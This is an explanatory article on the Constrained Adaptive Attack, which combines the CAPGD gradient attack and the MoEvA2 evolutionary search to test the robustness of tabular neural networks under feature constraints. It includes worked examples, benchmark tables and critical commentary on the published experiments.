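# The Constrained Adaptive Attack: combining gradient and evolutionary search to test tabular models

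## What an attack on a tabular model has to achieve

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) measures how easily small changes to the input can make a neural network misclassify tabular data. Banks, hospitals and network operators keep this kind of data in tables, where each row describes one case, such as a loan request or a patient, and each column holds one feature of that case. A network can classify ordinary rows accurately and still misclassify a row that somebody has altered on purpose. Researchers call such a row an adversarial example. To find adversarial examples, CAA first runs a fast gradient attack, CAPGD, on every row, then runs a slow evolutionary search, MoEvA2, on the rows for which CAPGD found none.

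Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy presented the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Simonetto and Cordy work at the University of Luxembourg; Ghamizi was at LIST, a research institute in Luxembourg, and at RIKEN AIP in Japan. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) had already devised a language for the rules that tabular data must satisfy, and built MoEvA2 on it, in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) then described an earlier version of CAA in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*. That version ran three attacks in sequence, while the 2024 version runs two.

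An attack on a tabular model has to change the model's decision while keeping the input valid. An attacker can slightly change any pixel in a photograph and still have a photograph, but tabular data often has to follow rules. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to find a slightly different version that it would accept. The applicant's date of birth cannot change, the number of bank accounts must be a whole number, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total. A bank that checks its inputs will quarantine an application that breaks one of these rules and refuse the loan, even if the change would have fooled the model.

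### Classifier, distance and budget

The applicant's row is a list of d numbers, x, and its correct class is y. The classifier h computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a change δ, also a list of d numbers, and submits x + δ.

CAA measures the size of a change by its L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the attacker may use. The features need a common scale for this distance to be meaningful, and the 2021 framework rescales each one to the range from 0 to 1. In the CAA paper, ε is 0.5 on that scale for every dataset, which is enough to move one feature by half its range, or 25 features by a tenth each. The largest possible distance is the square root of the number of features, about 6.9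 for the credit dataset and 27.5 for the largest dataset in the tests.

Simonetto and colleagues chose the L2 distance on the grounds that it suits both numerical and categorical features, which is debatable. The credit data stores each category as a separate yes/no column, so switching category changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of √2 (about 1.41). If the experiments measure distance on those columns, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 can never switch a category.

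With images, a small distance budget more or less guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing, so the old label still applies. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of 53 studies, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, that this guarantee fails for tables. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature but makes the applicant a worse risk, so a model is right to change its answer. The formal problem assumes that x + δ keeps the label y, so some of what an attack counts as a model's error may be a sensible response to a different applicant.

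### The four kinds of constraint

The rules that make a row possible come in four kinds, and CAA takes all of them from the 2021 framework.

Immutable features are those that an attacker cannot change. In the credit dataset, these are the 19 features under the lender's control. Boundaries are the lowest and highest values each feature can take, which for the credit data are the extremes in the training set. A feature's type can be continuous, discrete (such as whole numbers) or categorical (one entry from a fixed list). An attack that ignores types can produce invalid values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), HopSkipJumpAttack, which was designed for images, put values as high as 247,739 into a column that should hold one of a few codes for the state of a network connection.

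Feature relationships tie several columns together, and they cause most of the trouble. The credit dataset has a good example. The monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the formula gives an instalment of $332.14. If the applicant asks for $9,000 instead, the instalment has to drop to $298.93. An attack that lowers the amount but not the instalment produces a row for a loan that cannot exist. An equation like this is much stricter than a boundary, because changing just one of its four columns almost always breaks it.

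The constraint language can express any comparison (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >) between arithmetic expressions, and can join comparisons with "and" and "or". One rule for the credit data reads:

(term = 36 or term = 60) and open accounts ≤ total accounts

The expressions may also refer to a feature's value before the attack, so rules can restrict how the feature changes, for example that an attacker may add network connections but not remove them. Ω is the full set of rules, and x ⊨ Ω means that the row x satisfies all of them.

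Any row that comes from a real loan or a real patient satisfies Ω by construction, but a row can also satisfy every rule on the list and describe no real person, because the list contains only the rules its writers thought of. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an income that is unusual for the applicant's employment status, which no formula forbids but a loan officer might well question.

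### Three conditions for success

The attack succeeds on a row if it finds a change δ that meets three conditions at once:

1. The model gives the wrong class: its prediction for x + δ differs from y.
2. The changed row is possible: x + δ ⊨ Ω.
3. The change is small enough: the L2 distance between x and x + δ is at most ε.

A row that meets all three is a valid adversarial example, and CAA runs exactly this check on whatever its two component attacks return.

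An attack has to fool the model and satisfy the constraints at the same time, because a row repaired afterwards may no longer fool the model. In the 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues tried projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack on image classifiers, against two tabular networks. On the botnet-detection network, PGD caused a misclassification for 100% of the original rows, but none of the changed rows satisfied the constraints. They then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver, which found a nearby valid row every time, but the network classified all of these rows correctly. On the credit network, PGD fooled the model on 22.2% of rows, none of them valid, and repairing the rows afterwards did not work there either.

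The experiments also assume that the attacker knows the model, its parameters, the features and the rules. No actual loan applicant knows all of this. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic because the aim is to learn how badly the model can fail. A test that relied on the attacker's ignorance would stop being informative once somebody leaked the model.

### Robust accuracy

The resulting score is robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it for image classifiers as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. A lower score means a stronger attack or a weaker model. For CAA, three counting rules change what the score means.

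The attack starts only from examples of the critical class (bad loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, patients who died), because someone who forges a loan request wants it approved. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that robust accuracy on a single class is the same as recall, the share of true cases that the model catches. A model that rejects every applicant therefore has a robust accuracy of 100%, so this figure needs to be reported with a measure of performance on the other class.

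Rows that the model already gets wrong count as errors, and the attack skips them. One of the credit models in the CAA experiments catches 69.5% of bad loans before any attack, so out of 1,000 bad loans, 305 are errors from the start. If an attack found valid adversarial examples for 400 of the remaining 695, robust accuracy would be 29.5%, while the attack's success rate on the rows it tried would be 57.6%. The two figures would add up to 100% if the model had classified every row correctly before the attack.

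Attack outputs that break a constraint count as successes for the model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark that uses CAA to rank defences, replaces each invalid row with the original and records it as correctly classified. This is fair to a model that sits behind an input check, but it also means that an attack that often breaks constraints makes a model look more robust than it is. Under this rule, plain PGD would not have lowered the accuracy of either network in the 2021 experiments.

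A model's true robust accuracy is the share of rows that it classifies correctly and for which no valid adversarial example exists. A worst-case adversary would measure this value because it finds a valid example whenever one exists. A real attack may fail to find one, in which case the row is wrongly counted as robust. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value, but not lower.

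Every reported figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness. Researchers accept bounds because, for image models, proving that no change within the budget alters the prediction is in general computationally intractable, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. A stronger attack brings the bound closer to the true value, but we can't tell from a failed attack alone how much further a better one would lower it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) addresses this problem by checking whether an attack can break a model with a known weakness.

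### The datasets and the models

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on four public datasets, which they picked because each comes with relations between its features.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Relations between features | Critical class (share of rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14: 7 linear, 7 if-then | Phishing addresses (50%) |
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10: 3 linear, 7 non-linear | Bad loans (20%) |
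| CTU | Botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | 360: 326 linear, 34 non-linear | Botnet traffic (0.7%) |
| WIDS | Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30, all linear | Patients who died (8.6%) |

URL is the easiest of the four. Under its rules, for example, a hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address containing "http" must also contain a slash.

LCLD comes from the loan records of Lending Club, an American lender. Lending Club accepted every loan in the data, although the CAA papers use the word "rejected" for some of them. The critical class consists of loans that the lender later wrote off, and the model has to predict the write-off at the time of the loan request. The 28 features become 47 columns when each category gets its own column. The reported number of relations differs slightly between papers, and also within *TabularBench*, where the main table lists 9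 for LCLD and 31 for WIDS and the appendix lists 10 and 30.

CTU has more than ten times as many relations as any other dataset. Of its 360 rules, 324 are simple orderings between traffic statistics such as minimum, maximum and sum. Another 34 limit the average packet size to 1,500 bytes. The last two are equations, one for packets sent and one for packets received. Each requires two different packet totals to be equal and involves 90 features, so an attacker who changes one of those features has to change at least one other to keep the totals equal.

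On each dataset the authors trained five kinds of neural network, all from a survey of deep learning for tables:

- TabTransformer uses self-attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to represent each category in the context of the others.
- TabNet runs several small networks in sequence, and each uses attention to pick the features it will work with.
- RLN (Regularization Learning Networks) learns how strongly to penalise its weights, which leaves very few connections active.
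- STG (Stochastic Gates) selects features with random gates that it learns to open or shut.
- VIME (Value Imputation and Mask Estimation) learns partly from rows without labels.

Training five architectures on each of four datasets gives 20 models. Before any attack, they correctly classify 92.5% to 94.4% of the critical class on URL, 95.1% to 97.8% on CTU, 72.3% to 79.7% on WIDS, and 66.4% to 69.5% on LCLD. An attack can only lower these figures, so a robust accuracy of 60% would be a large drop for a URL model but a fairly small one for an LCLD credit model.

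## How the gradient attack and the evolutionary search work

CAPGD takes one row and calculates which direction to move it in. MoEvA2 makes many altered copies of the row, keeps the promising ones and alters those again. Both attacks use the same method to measure how close a row is to obeying the rules. A plain yes or no would not show whether a change had brought the row closer.

### Turning rules into penalties

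The 2021 framework translates every constraint ω into a penalty function, penalty(x, ω). The penalty is zero if the row x satisfies the constraint, and it grows the further x is from satisfying it. Simonetto and colleagues give a translation for each construct in their constraint language:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
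| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny number |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of the two penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of the two penalties |

The credit rule "(term = 36 or term = 60) and open accounts ≤ total accounts" becomes

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

If a borrower has a 40-month loan and is listed with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total, the penalty is 4 for the loan term plus 2 for the accounts, or 6. Shortening the loan to 38 months would still leave it invalid but would lower the penalty to 4, and an attack can use that drop to move toward valid values. Because the penalties for all the rules are added together, a rule about thousands of dollars can outweigh a rule about a handful of accounts unless the features share a common scale.

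### CAPGD

The gradient of a quantity lists, for each feature, how fast the quantity rises as that feature increases. A computer can calculate the whole list for a neural network in a single backward pass through its layers. CAPGD follows the gradient of this loss:

L′(x) = l(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

Here l is the classification loss, the usual measure of a model's error during training. It is low when the model is confident in the correct class y and high when the model is wrong. Raising L′ therefore pushes the row towards being misclassified and towards obeying the rules, where those two aims don't conflict.

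In each iteration, CAPGD does the following:

1. It moves the row along the gradient, by an amount that depends on the step size η.
2. If the row is now further than ε from the original, it projects the row back to the allowed distance. For the L2 distance this means shrinking the whole change in proportion, so with ε = 0.5 a change of length 0.8 shrinks to 62.5% of its size.
3. It adds three quarters of this move to one quarter of the previous iteration's move, which smooths the path, and projects again.
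4. It repairs features that an equation fixes.

CAPGD includes the repair because gradient steps can bring the two sides of an equation close together but almost never make them exactly equal. If a rule has the form "feature = expression", CAPGD computes the expression and overwrites the feature with the result. In the earlier loan example, if an attack lowered the amount to $9,000, the repair would set the instalment to $298.93. The repair can push the row beyond the allowed distance again, in which case the next projection pulls it back. The repair does not apply to rules of any other form, such as the two CTU equations, which have a sum on each side and so no single feature to overwrite.

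The step size η starts at 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and shrinks when progress stalls. Simonetto and colleagues took this idea from Croce and Hein's work on image classifiers. At each checkpoint, CAPGD halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and η was not halved there. In a run of 10 iterations, their formula puts checkpoints at iterations 3 and 5 and at every iteration after that.

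The older gradient attack, C-PGD, shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, regardless of how the loss changes. In a run of 10 iterations, its formula sets the first step to a tenth of ε and makes each later step a tenth of the previous one. If every gradient has length 1, the steps together cover at most a ninth of the allowed distance. The CAA paper used these settings when it compared the two attacks, so C-PGD could move very little.

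CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the allowed distance. The original row satisfies every rule, but starting there may lead the attack to a region where every row that fools the model is invalid. The random start gives the attack another chance to find a valid row that fools the model.

Simonetto and colleagues removed these components one at a time and measured how much each removal weakened the attack. The TabNet model's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data was 10.2% under the full attack and 42.3% with a fixed step size. Removing either starting point weakened the attack on all three datasets where CAPGD works at all. Removing the repair made a clear difference only on the credit data, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. This fits how the repair works, since the credit data has an equation with a single feature on one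 side.

CAPGD returns the row with the highest loss it found. This row is not always valid, because a big enough gain in classification loss can outweigh a small penalty. CAA's final check rejects invalid rows, but CAPGD may have passed through a valid adversarial example with a slightly lower loss and not saved it.

In the CAA experiments, CAPGD runs for 10 iterations from each of two starting points, which takes about 20 gradient calculations per row. CAPGD can only attack models that provide a useful gradient, so it works on neural networks but not on random forests, whose many decision trees make the output change in jumps.

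### The three objectives of MoEvA2

MoEvA2 submits rows to the model and uses the scores it returns instead of gradients. It also needs the list of rules and the list of features that an attacker can change. Dyrmishi and colleagues classify it as a black-box attack because it only queries the model, while its inventors call it grey-box.

For an original row x₀, MoEvA2 tries to make three numbers as small as possible:

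- g₁(x) = h(x), the model's probability that the row belongs to the critical class, such as bad loans
- g₂(x) = ‖x − x₀‖₂, the L2 distance from the original row
- g₃(x) = Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ), the total penalty

The three conditions for success become g₁ < t, g₂ ≤ ε and g₃ = 0, where t is the model's decision threshold. The search can run without the value of t, because lowering g₁ helps whatever the threshold is. With more than two classes, g₁ becomes the probability of the correct class. If the attacker wants one particular wrong class, g₁ is 1 minus the probability of that class.

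The objectives don't depend on the type of model. In 2025, Djilani and colleagues used the same three objectives against TabPFN and TabICL, large pre-trained networks that read a table of labelled rows as part of their input.

CAPGD adds misclassification and penalties into one number, which fixes their relative weight. MoEvA2 keeps its three objectives separate and compares rows by Pareto dominance. Row a dominates row b if a is no worse than b on all three objectives and better on at least one. If a fools the model more but lies further from the original, neither dominates the other, which is a reason to keep both in the search.

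MoEvA2's objective of minimizing distance does not quite suit CAA. Robust accuracy does not reward smaller changes, so when ε is 0.5, a change of 0.1 and a change of 0.49 each count as one success. MoEvA2 still minimizes the distance, so part of its population consists of rows that are closer to the original than they need to be.

### What happens in a generation

MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate rows and improves it over many rounds, called generations. It builds on R-NSGA-III, which Vesikar, Deb and Blank published in 2018 as a general method for problems with several objectives.

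The population starts as identical copies of the original row. In early trials, Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from random rows. The original already satisfies every rule, so slightly changed copies have a good chance of satisfying them too.

For crossover, the algorithm picks pairs of parents from the population. The main text of the 2021 framework describes a tournament in which the dominant row of two wins, while the appendix describes a random choice. Two-point crossover then cuts both parents at the same two places in the list of features and swaps the values between the cuts. Each child inherits every value from one parent or the other, so a rule that both parents satisfy often survives, especially if its features all lie between the cuts or all lie outside them. In the first generation, crossover changes nothing because all the parents are identical.

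**Mutation.** Polynomial mutation makes random changes to the children's features. In its standard form it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and moves the feature by a fraction d of its range:

d = (2u)^(1/(η+1)) − 1 if u is below 0.5, and d = 1 − (2 − 2u)^(1/(η+1)) otherwise

This η is a mutation setting, unrelated to CAPGD's step size. With η = 20, a common choice, half of all mutations move a feature by less than about 3% of its range, and large jumps are rare but possible. MoEvA2 mutates only the features an attacker can change and keeps them within their boundaries, so mutation never breaks a rule about a single feature. It can still break a relation between features, and g₃ measures that violation.

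**Survival.** Adding the children makes the population too large, so the algorithm uses non-dominated sorting to decide which rows to keep. The first front contains the rows that no other row dominates. The second contains the rows dominated only by rows in the first front, and so on. The algorithm keeps whole fronts in order until the next one doesn't fit, then chooses among the rows in that front.

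The algorithm chooses which rows survive using reference directions, which are lines that spread out from a common point through the space of the three objectives. Each line represents a different balance between the objectives. The algorithm assigns each row to its nearest line and favours lines that have few survivors so far. This keeps the population varied, with some rows that fool the model strongly and others that stay close to the original.

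### A worked example

Take a made-up loan with three features: the amount, from $0 to $40,000, and the numbers of open accounts and total accounts, each from 0 to 20. The applicant wants $32,000 and has 6 open accounts out of a total of 10. The total cannot change, and the only relation is that open accounts cannot exceed it. Suppose that the model computes the probability of a bad loan as

h = 0.3 + 0.7 × amount − 0.6 × open accounts

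with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and predicts a bad loan at 0.5 or above. The original row scores 0.3 + 0.56 − 0.18 = 0.68.

After a few generations, a population of three contains the original row, row A (a $24,000 loan with 6 open accounts), and row B (a $32,000 loan with 11 open accounts, which breaks the rule). Crossover picks A and B as parents and cuts each row on either side of the open accounts value. One child, C, gets A's $24,000 loan and B's 11 accounts. Its score of 0.39 is low enough to fool the model, but it breaks the same rule as B because it has B's 11 accounts. The other child, D, gets B's $32,000 loan and A's 6 accounts, which makes it identical to the original.

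Mutation then changes C's open accounts from 11 to 9 and D's amount from $32,000 to $34,000. The five rows now compare as follows:

| Row | Amount | Open accounts | Score g₁ | Distance g₂ | Penalty g₃ | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $32,000 | 6 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | $24,000 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| B | $32,000 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| C | $24,000 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
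| D | $34,000 | 6 | 0.715 | 0.05 | 0 | 2 |

C's distance, for example, comes from a change of 0.20 in the amount and 0.15 in the open accounts: √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25.

C dominates B because it has a lower score and a lower penalty at the same distance. The original dominates D because D is farther from the original and has a higher score. Nothing dominates the original, A or C, so these three fill the next generation. C is also a valid adversarial example because its score is below 0.5, its distance is below ε = 0.5 and it breaks no rule.

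If the population had room for four, the search would use the reference directions to choose between B and D for the last place. If it had room for only two, the search would have to drop one row from the first front, possibly C. The sorting doesn't protect rows that have already succeeded. MoEvA2 returns only its last population, so a success dropped earlier is lost unless the search finds another. Simonetto and colleagues suspected this when longer searches did worse against one of their credit models. They repeated the search with a population ten times as large, and the success rate then kept rising with the number of generations.

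### Settings and cost

In CAA, MoEvA2 runs for 100 generations, producing 100 offspring in each and keeping 200 rows for the next. The TabularBench code's documentation lists a default population of 203, which is a negligible difference.

The model scores each new child once, and survivors keep their scores. The search therefore takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 model evaluations for each row it attacks, plus at most a couple of hundred for the starting population. For the 695 correctly classified loans in the earlier robust-accuracy example, it would take almost 7 million evaluations, whereas CAPGD would take about 14,000 gradient calculations. A gradient takes more computation than a score because it requires a backward pass as well as a forward one, but far less than 500 times as much.

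### The test that favoured the search

CAA includes MoEvA2 because it beat C-PGD in the paper on the 2021 framework, which appeared at IJCAI in 2022. Simonetto and colleagues attacked two small neural networks, one trained on the LCLD credit data and one on the CTU botnet data. They used 4,000 randomly chosen bad loans and all 389 botnet examples that the network had detected. C-PGD ran for 1,000 iterations. MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations on the credit data and for longer on the botnet data.

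The table gives the share of original rows for which each attack found a row that obeyed the rules within the allowed distance, a row that fooled the model, and a row that did both.

| Network | Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| CTU | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| CTU | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

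C-PGD's results on the credit network suggest that its two aims interfered with each other. Assuming it returned one row per loan, about 16% of its valid rows fooled the model, compared with about 32% of its invalid ones. On the botnet network, it never found a valid row. The authors attribute this to the 360 constraints, because each adds a loss term with its own gradient, and these gradients often point in different or even opposite directions.

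Doubling C-PGD's iterations to 2,000 raised its success rate on the credit network only from 9.85% to 10.75%, and the rate on the botnet network stayed at zero. MoEvA2 reached 84% on the credit network in only 12 generations and 95.45% in 50, while going from 100 generations to 200 added one percentage point.

MoEvA2 also found valid adversarial examples for random forests, which C-PGD cannot attack. Its success rates against them were much lower, from 5.41% on the botnet data to 41.51% on the credit data. The search can therefore often fail, even with the full set of rules and its full query budget.

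These success rates don't carry over directly to CAA, because the test used different networks and different allowed distances. The distance was 0.2 for the credit data and 4 for the botnet data, while CAA used 0.5 for both. The test is also weaker evidence against gradient attacks in general than the gap between 97.48% and 9.85% suggests, because C-PGD's design caused much of the problem. When Simonetto and colleagues later ran C-PGD and CAPGD for 10 iterations each on the RLN credit model, CAPGD succeeded on nearly all of the rows and C-PGD on practically none.

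## Why these two attacks were combined

CAPGD and MoEvA2 each find valid adversarial examples for rows on which the other fails, so running both gives a stricter test than running either alone. Croce and Hein used the same reasoning in AutoAttack, their 2020 test for image classifiers. CAA resembles AutoAttack but contains fewer attacks.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

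- APGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. This is the gradient attack whose step-size rule CAPGD borrows.
- APGD with the DLR loss (Difference of Logits Ratio), which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

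Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and kept them the same for all models and datasets, so nobody has to tune the attack to a new defence. The attack succeeds on an image if at least one of its four component attacks finds an adversarial example.

They give two reasons for using different kinds of attack. First, any single attack can fail badly on a particular model. One classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR. Second, two attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images. Another CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 33.61% under APGD with DLR and 31.19% under FAB, but only 29.35% when the successes of all four attacks were counted together.

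### How far CAA follows AutoAttack

CAA also has fixed settings and also counts a row as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. Simonetto and colleagues recommend it as the "minimal test" for new defences, the same words that Croce and Hein used for AutoAttack. The budgets are very different, though:

| | AutoAttack | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient attacks | 3 | 1 |
| Iterations in each gradient run | 100 | 10 |
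| Gradient iterations on an input that resists everything | about 1,900 | about 20 |
| Model queries by the search without gradients | 5,000 | about 10,000 |

AutoAttack's total is high because two of its gradient attacks run nine times, each time targeting a different wrong class. A model that separates good loans from bad ones has only one wrong class, so most of those runs would have no equivalent in CAA. The shorter runs also seem to weaken CAA only slightly. When Simonetto and colleagues raised CAPGD's iterations from 10 to 100, robust accuracy under CAA fell by at most 3.5 percentage points on any of their 20 models.

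CAA has nothing that corresponds to the DLR loss, which can't work with two classes. The loss uses the logits z, the raw class scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, max z_i is the highest logit among the other classes, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits overall. With two classes there is no third-highest logit, and using the second-highest instead gives the same loss for every correctly classified row. If the logits are 3 for the correct class and 1 for the other, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = −1. If they are 2.1 and 2.0, much closer to a misclassification, the loss is still −1. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The version of DLR that AutoAttack runs also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it needs at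 least four classes.

The purpose of DLR is to deal with very confident models. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is

p_other · (∇z_other − ∇z_y)

where p_other is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_other is close to zero and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions.

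A simpler loss, the difference between the two logits, avoids the factor p_other and works with two classes. Its gradient, ∇z_other − ∇z_y, points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy, so adding it as a second loss would probably help CAA less than DLR helps AutoAttack. It could still matter when the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. It could also matter because CAPGD subtracts the rule penalties from the classification loss. As a model becomes more confident, the classification part of the gradient shrinks while the penalty part does not, so CAPGD gives the rules increasing weight.

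MoEvA2 needs no gradient, so it can still work when CAA's gradient attack fails, much as Square Attack can in AutoAttack. But MoEvA2 ranks rows by the model's probability, so if that probability rounds to exactly 1 for every candidate, it can't rank them by how close they come to fooling the model.

### How Simonetto and colleagues chose the pair

AutoAttack combines attacks chosen from a large literature on images, but there were few attacks to choose from for tables. Of the earlier attacks that Simonetto and colleagues reviewed, only C-PGD and MoEvA2 could handle relations between features. Although LowProFool and BF* cannot, the researchers also tested them because both had public code and accepted continuous features.

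CAPGD made the other two gradient attacks redundant. It found valid adversarial examples for all 132 inputs that C-PGD succeeded on, all 3 that LowProFool succeeded on, and 6,597 more. CAPGD ran for only 10 iterations, while LowProFool ran for 20,000.

BF* is a graph search that Kulynych and colleagues introduced in 2018. It treats each version of a row as a point in a graph, with links to the versions that differ from it by one permitted change, and explores the most promising points first. To keep the graph finite, Simonetto and colleagues divided each numerical feature into 150 bins. They then compared BF* with CAPGD and MoEvA2 on all 20 models:

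| Attacks that succeeded | Inputs |
|---|---|
| CAPGD only | 477 |
| MoEvA2 only | 953 |
| BF* only | 5 |
| CAPGD and MoEvA2 | 5,299 |
| MoEvA2 and BF* | 357 |
| CAPGD and BF* | 3 |
| All three | 953 |

Across the rows, CAPGD broke a total of 6,732 inputs, MoEvA2 broke 7,562, and the two together broke 8,042. Adding BF* would bring the total to 8,047.

Simonetto and colleagues left BF* out of CAA because those five extra inputs would take too much computing time. The reported times for BF* add up to almost six hours over the 20 models, compared with 28 minutes for MoEvA2 and a little over a minute for CAPGD. Nearly three of the six hours were spent on a single model, TabNet on the intensive-care data, where BF* still left a robust accuracy of 73.1%. BF* beat CAA once, against the STG credit model, lowering robust accuracy to 53.0% compared with 53.6% for CAA.

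The counts make each attack look somewhat stronger than it would in a single run of CAA, because an input counts as broken if the attack succeeded in any of five runs with different random seeds. The table also counts each combination of row and model separately, so one loan can appear up to five times, once for each credit model. Neither point changes the case for combining the two attacks, since CAPGD adds 480 broken inputs and BF* adds only 5.

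### Why they succeed on different rows

CAPGD and MoEvA2 have trouble with different rules. Simonetto and colleagues measured this in 2023 on the TabTransformer credit model. They checked how often the rows from each attack satisfied each of nine relations:

| Relation | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compound rule with an inequality | 96.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| An inequality | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
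| An equation | 100% | 100% | 31.7% |
| Another equation | 100% | 100% | 8.2% |
| The other five relations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gradient attacks always satisfy the two equations because they include the repair step, which MoEvA2 lacks. If a mutation in MoEvA2 changes the loan amount, the monthly instalment is wrong unless another random change sets it to exactly the right value.

The percentages in the table, including the 8.2%, probably describe all the candidate rows in MoEvA2's final populations, where one valid row out of 200 is enough for a success. They can't be shares of loans, because MoEvA2 lowered this model's accuracy from 70.6% to 15.0%, which means it found a valid adversarial example for 79% of the loans it attacked.

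The valid rows that MoEvA2 does find presumably leave the features in those two equations unchanged, since the original loan already satisfies both. CAPGD can change the loan amount and recalculate the instalment, so it can reach versions of a loan that MoEvA2 would find only by luck.

The 2024 experiments partly support this explanation. Against the VIME credit model, CAPGD left a robust accuracy of 2.6% and MoEvA2 left 24.1%. Without the repair, CAPGD left 17.9%, so the repair accounts for most of the difference between the two attacks. But MoEvA2 did better than CAPGD against TabNet and TabTransformer, where the attacks had to satisfy the same equations, so the model's architecture matters as well as the rules. On the intensive-care data, CAPGD did better against all five models, and the repair made almost no difference. CAPGD may have done better there because MoEvA2 has only 100 generations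 to find a good combination of up to 186 features, while a gradient gives a direction for all of them at once.

On the botnet dataset, CTU, MoEvA2 has the advantage instead. Simonetto and colleagues report that CAPGD found no valid adversarial example for any of the five CTU models. MoEvA2 succeeded on every row that the TabNet model had classified correctly, 57% of such rows for the VIME model, 4% for the RLN model and none for the other two.

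Moving many features at once is a handicap on this dataset, because a gradient step almost always breaks the two equations between packet totals, and CAPGD cannot repair them. MoEvA2 can keep both equations intact by changing only features outside them. The equations involve at most 180 of the 432 features an attacker can change, so at least 252 remain. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that CAPGD becomes less effective as the rules become more numerous or involve more features.

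### The earlier version with three attacks

The 2023 version of CAA ran C-PGD first, then CAPGD, then MoEvA2, and each attack after the first received only the inputs on which the earlier ones had failed. Simonetto and colleagues illustrate this with the TabTransformer credit model, where the two gradient attacks together succeeded on 43.3% of the loans and left 56.7% for MoEvA2. The separate shares they give for the two gradient attacks, 17.3% and 15.1%, add up to only 32.4%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

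C-PGD earned its place in that version. It left a lower robust accuracy than CAPGD on four of the six phishing and credit models. In 2024 it hardly worked at all. The table gives the robust accuracy after each attack, in percent:

| Model | C-PGD, 2023 | C-PGD, 2024 | CAPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 21.8 | 91.9 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
| URL, RLN | 21.7 | 92.8 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
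| URL, VIME | 54.7 | 90.7 | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 58.4 | 69.5 | 47.7 | 27.1 |
| LCLD, RLN | 1.9 | 68.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 |
| LCLD, VIME | 13.7 | 67.0 | 36.9 | 2.6 |

The models can't explain the collapse of C-PGD. Before any attack, the three URL models have the same accuracy in both papers, and the accuracy of the LCLD models differs between the papers by about one point at most. Both papers also use an allowed distance of 0.5 and 10 iterations.

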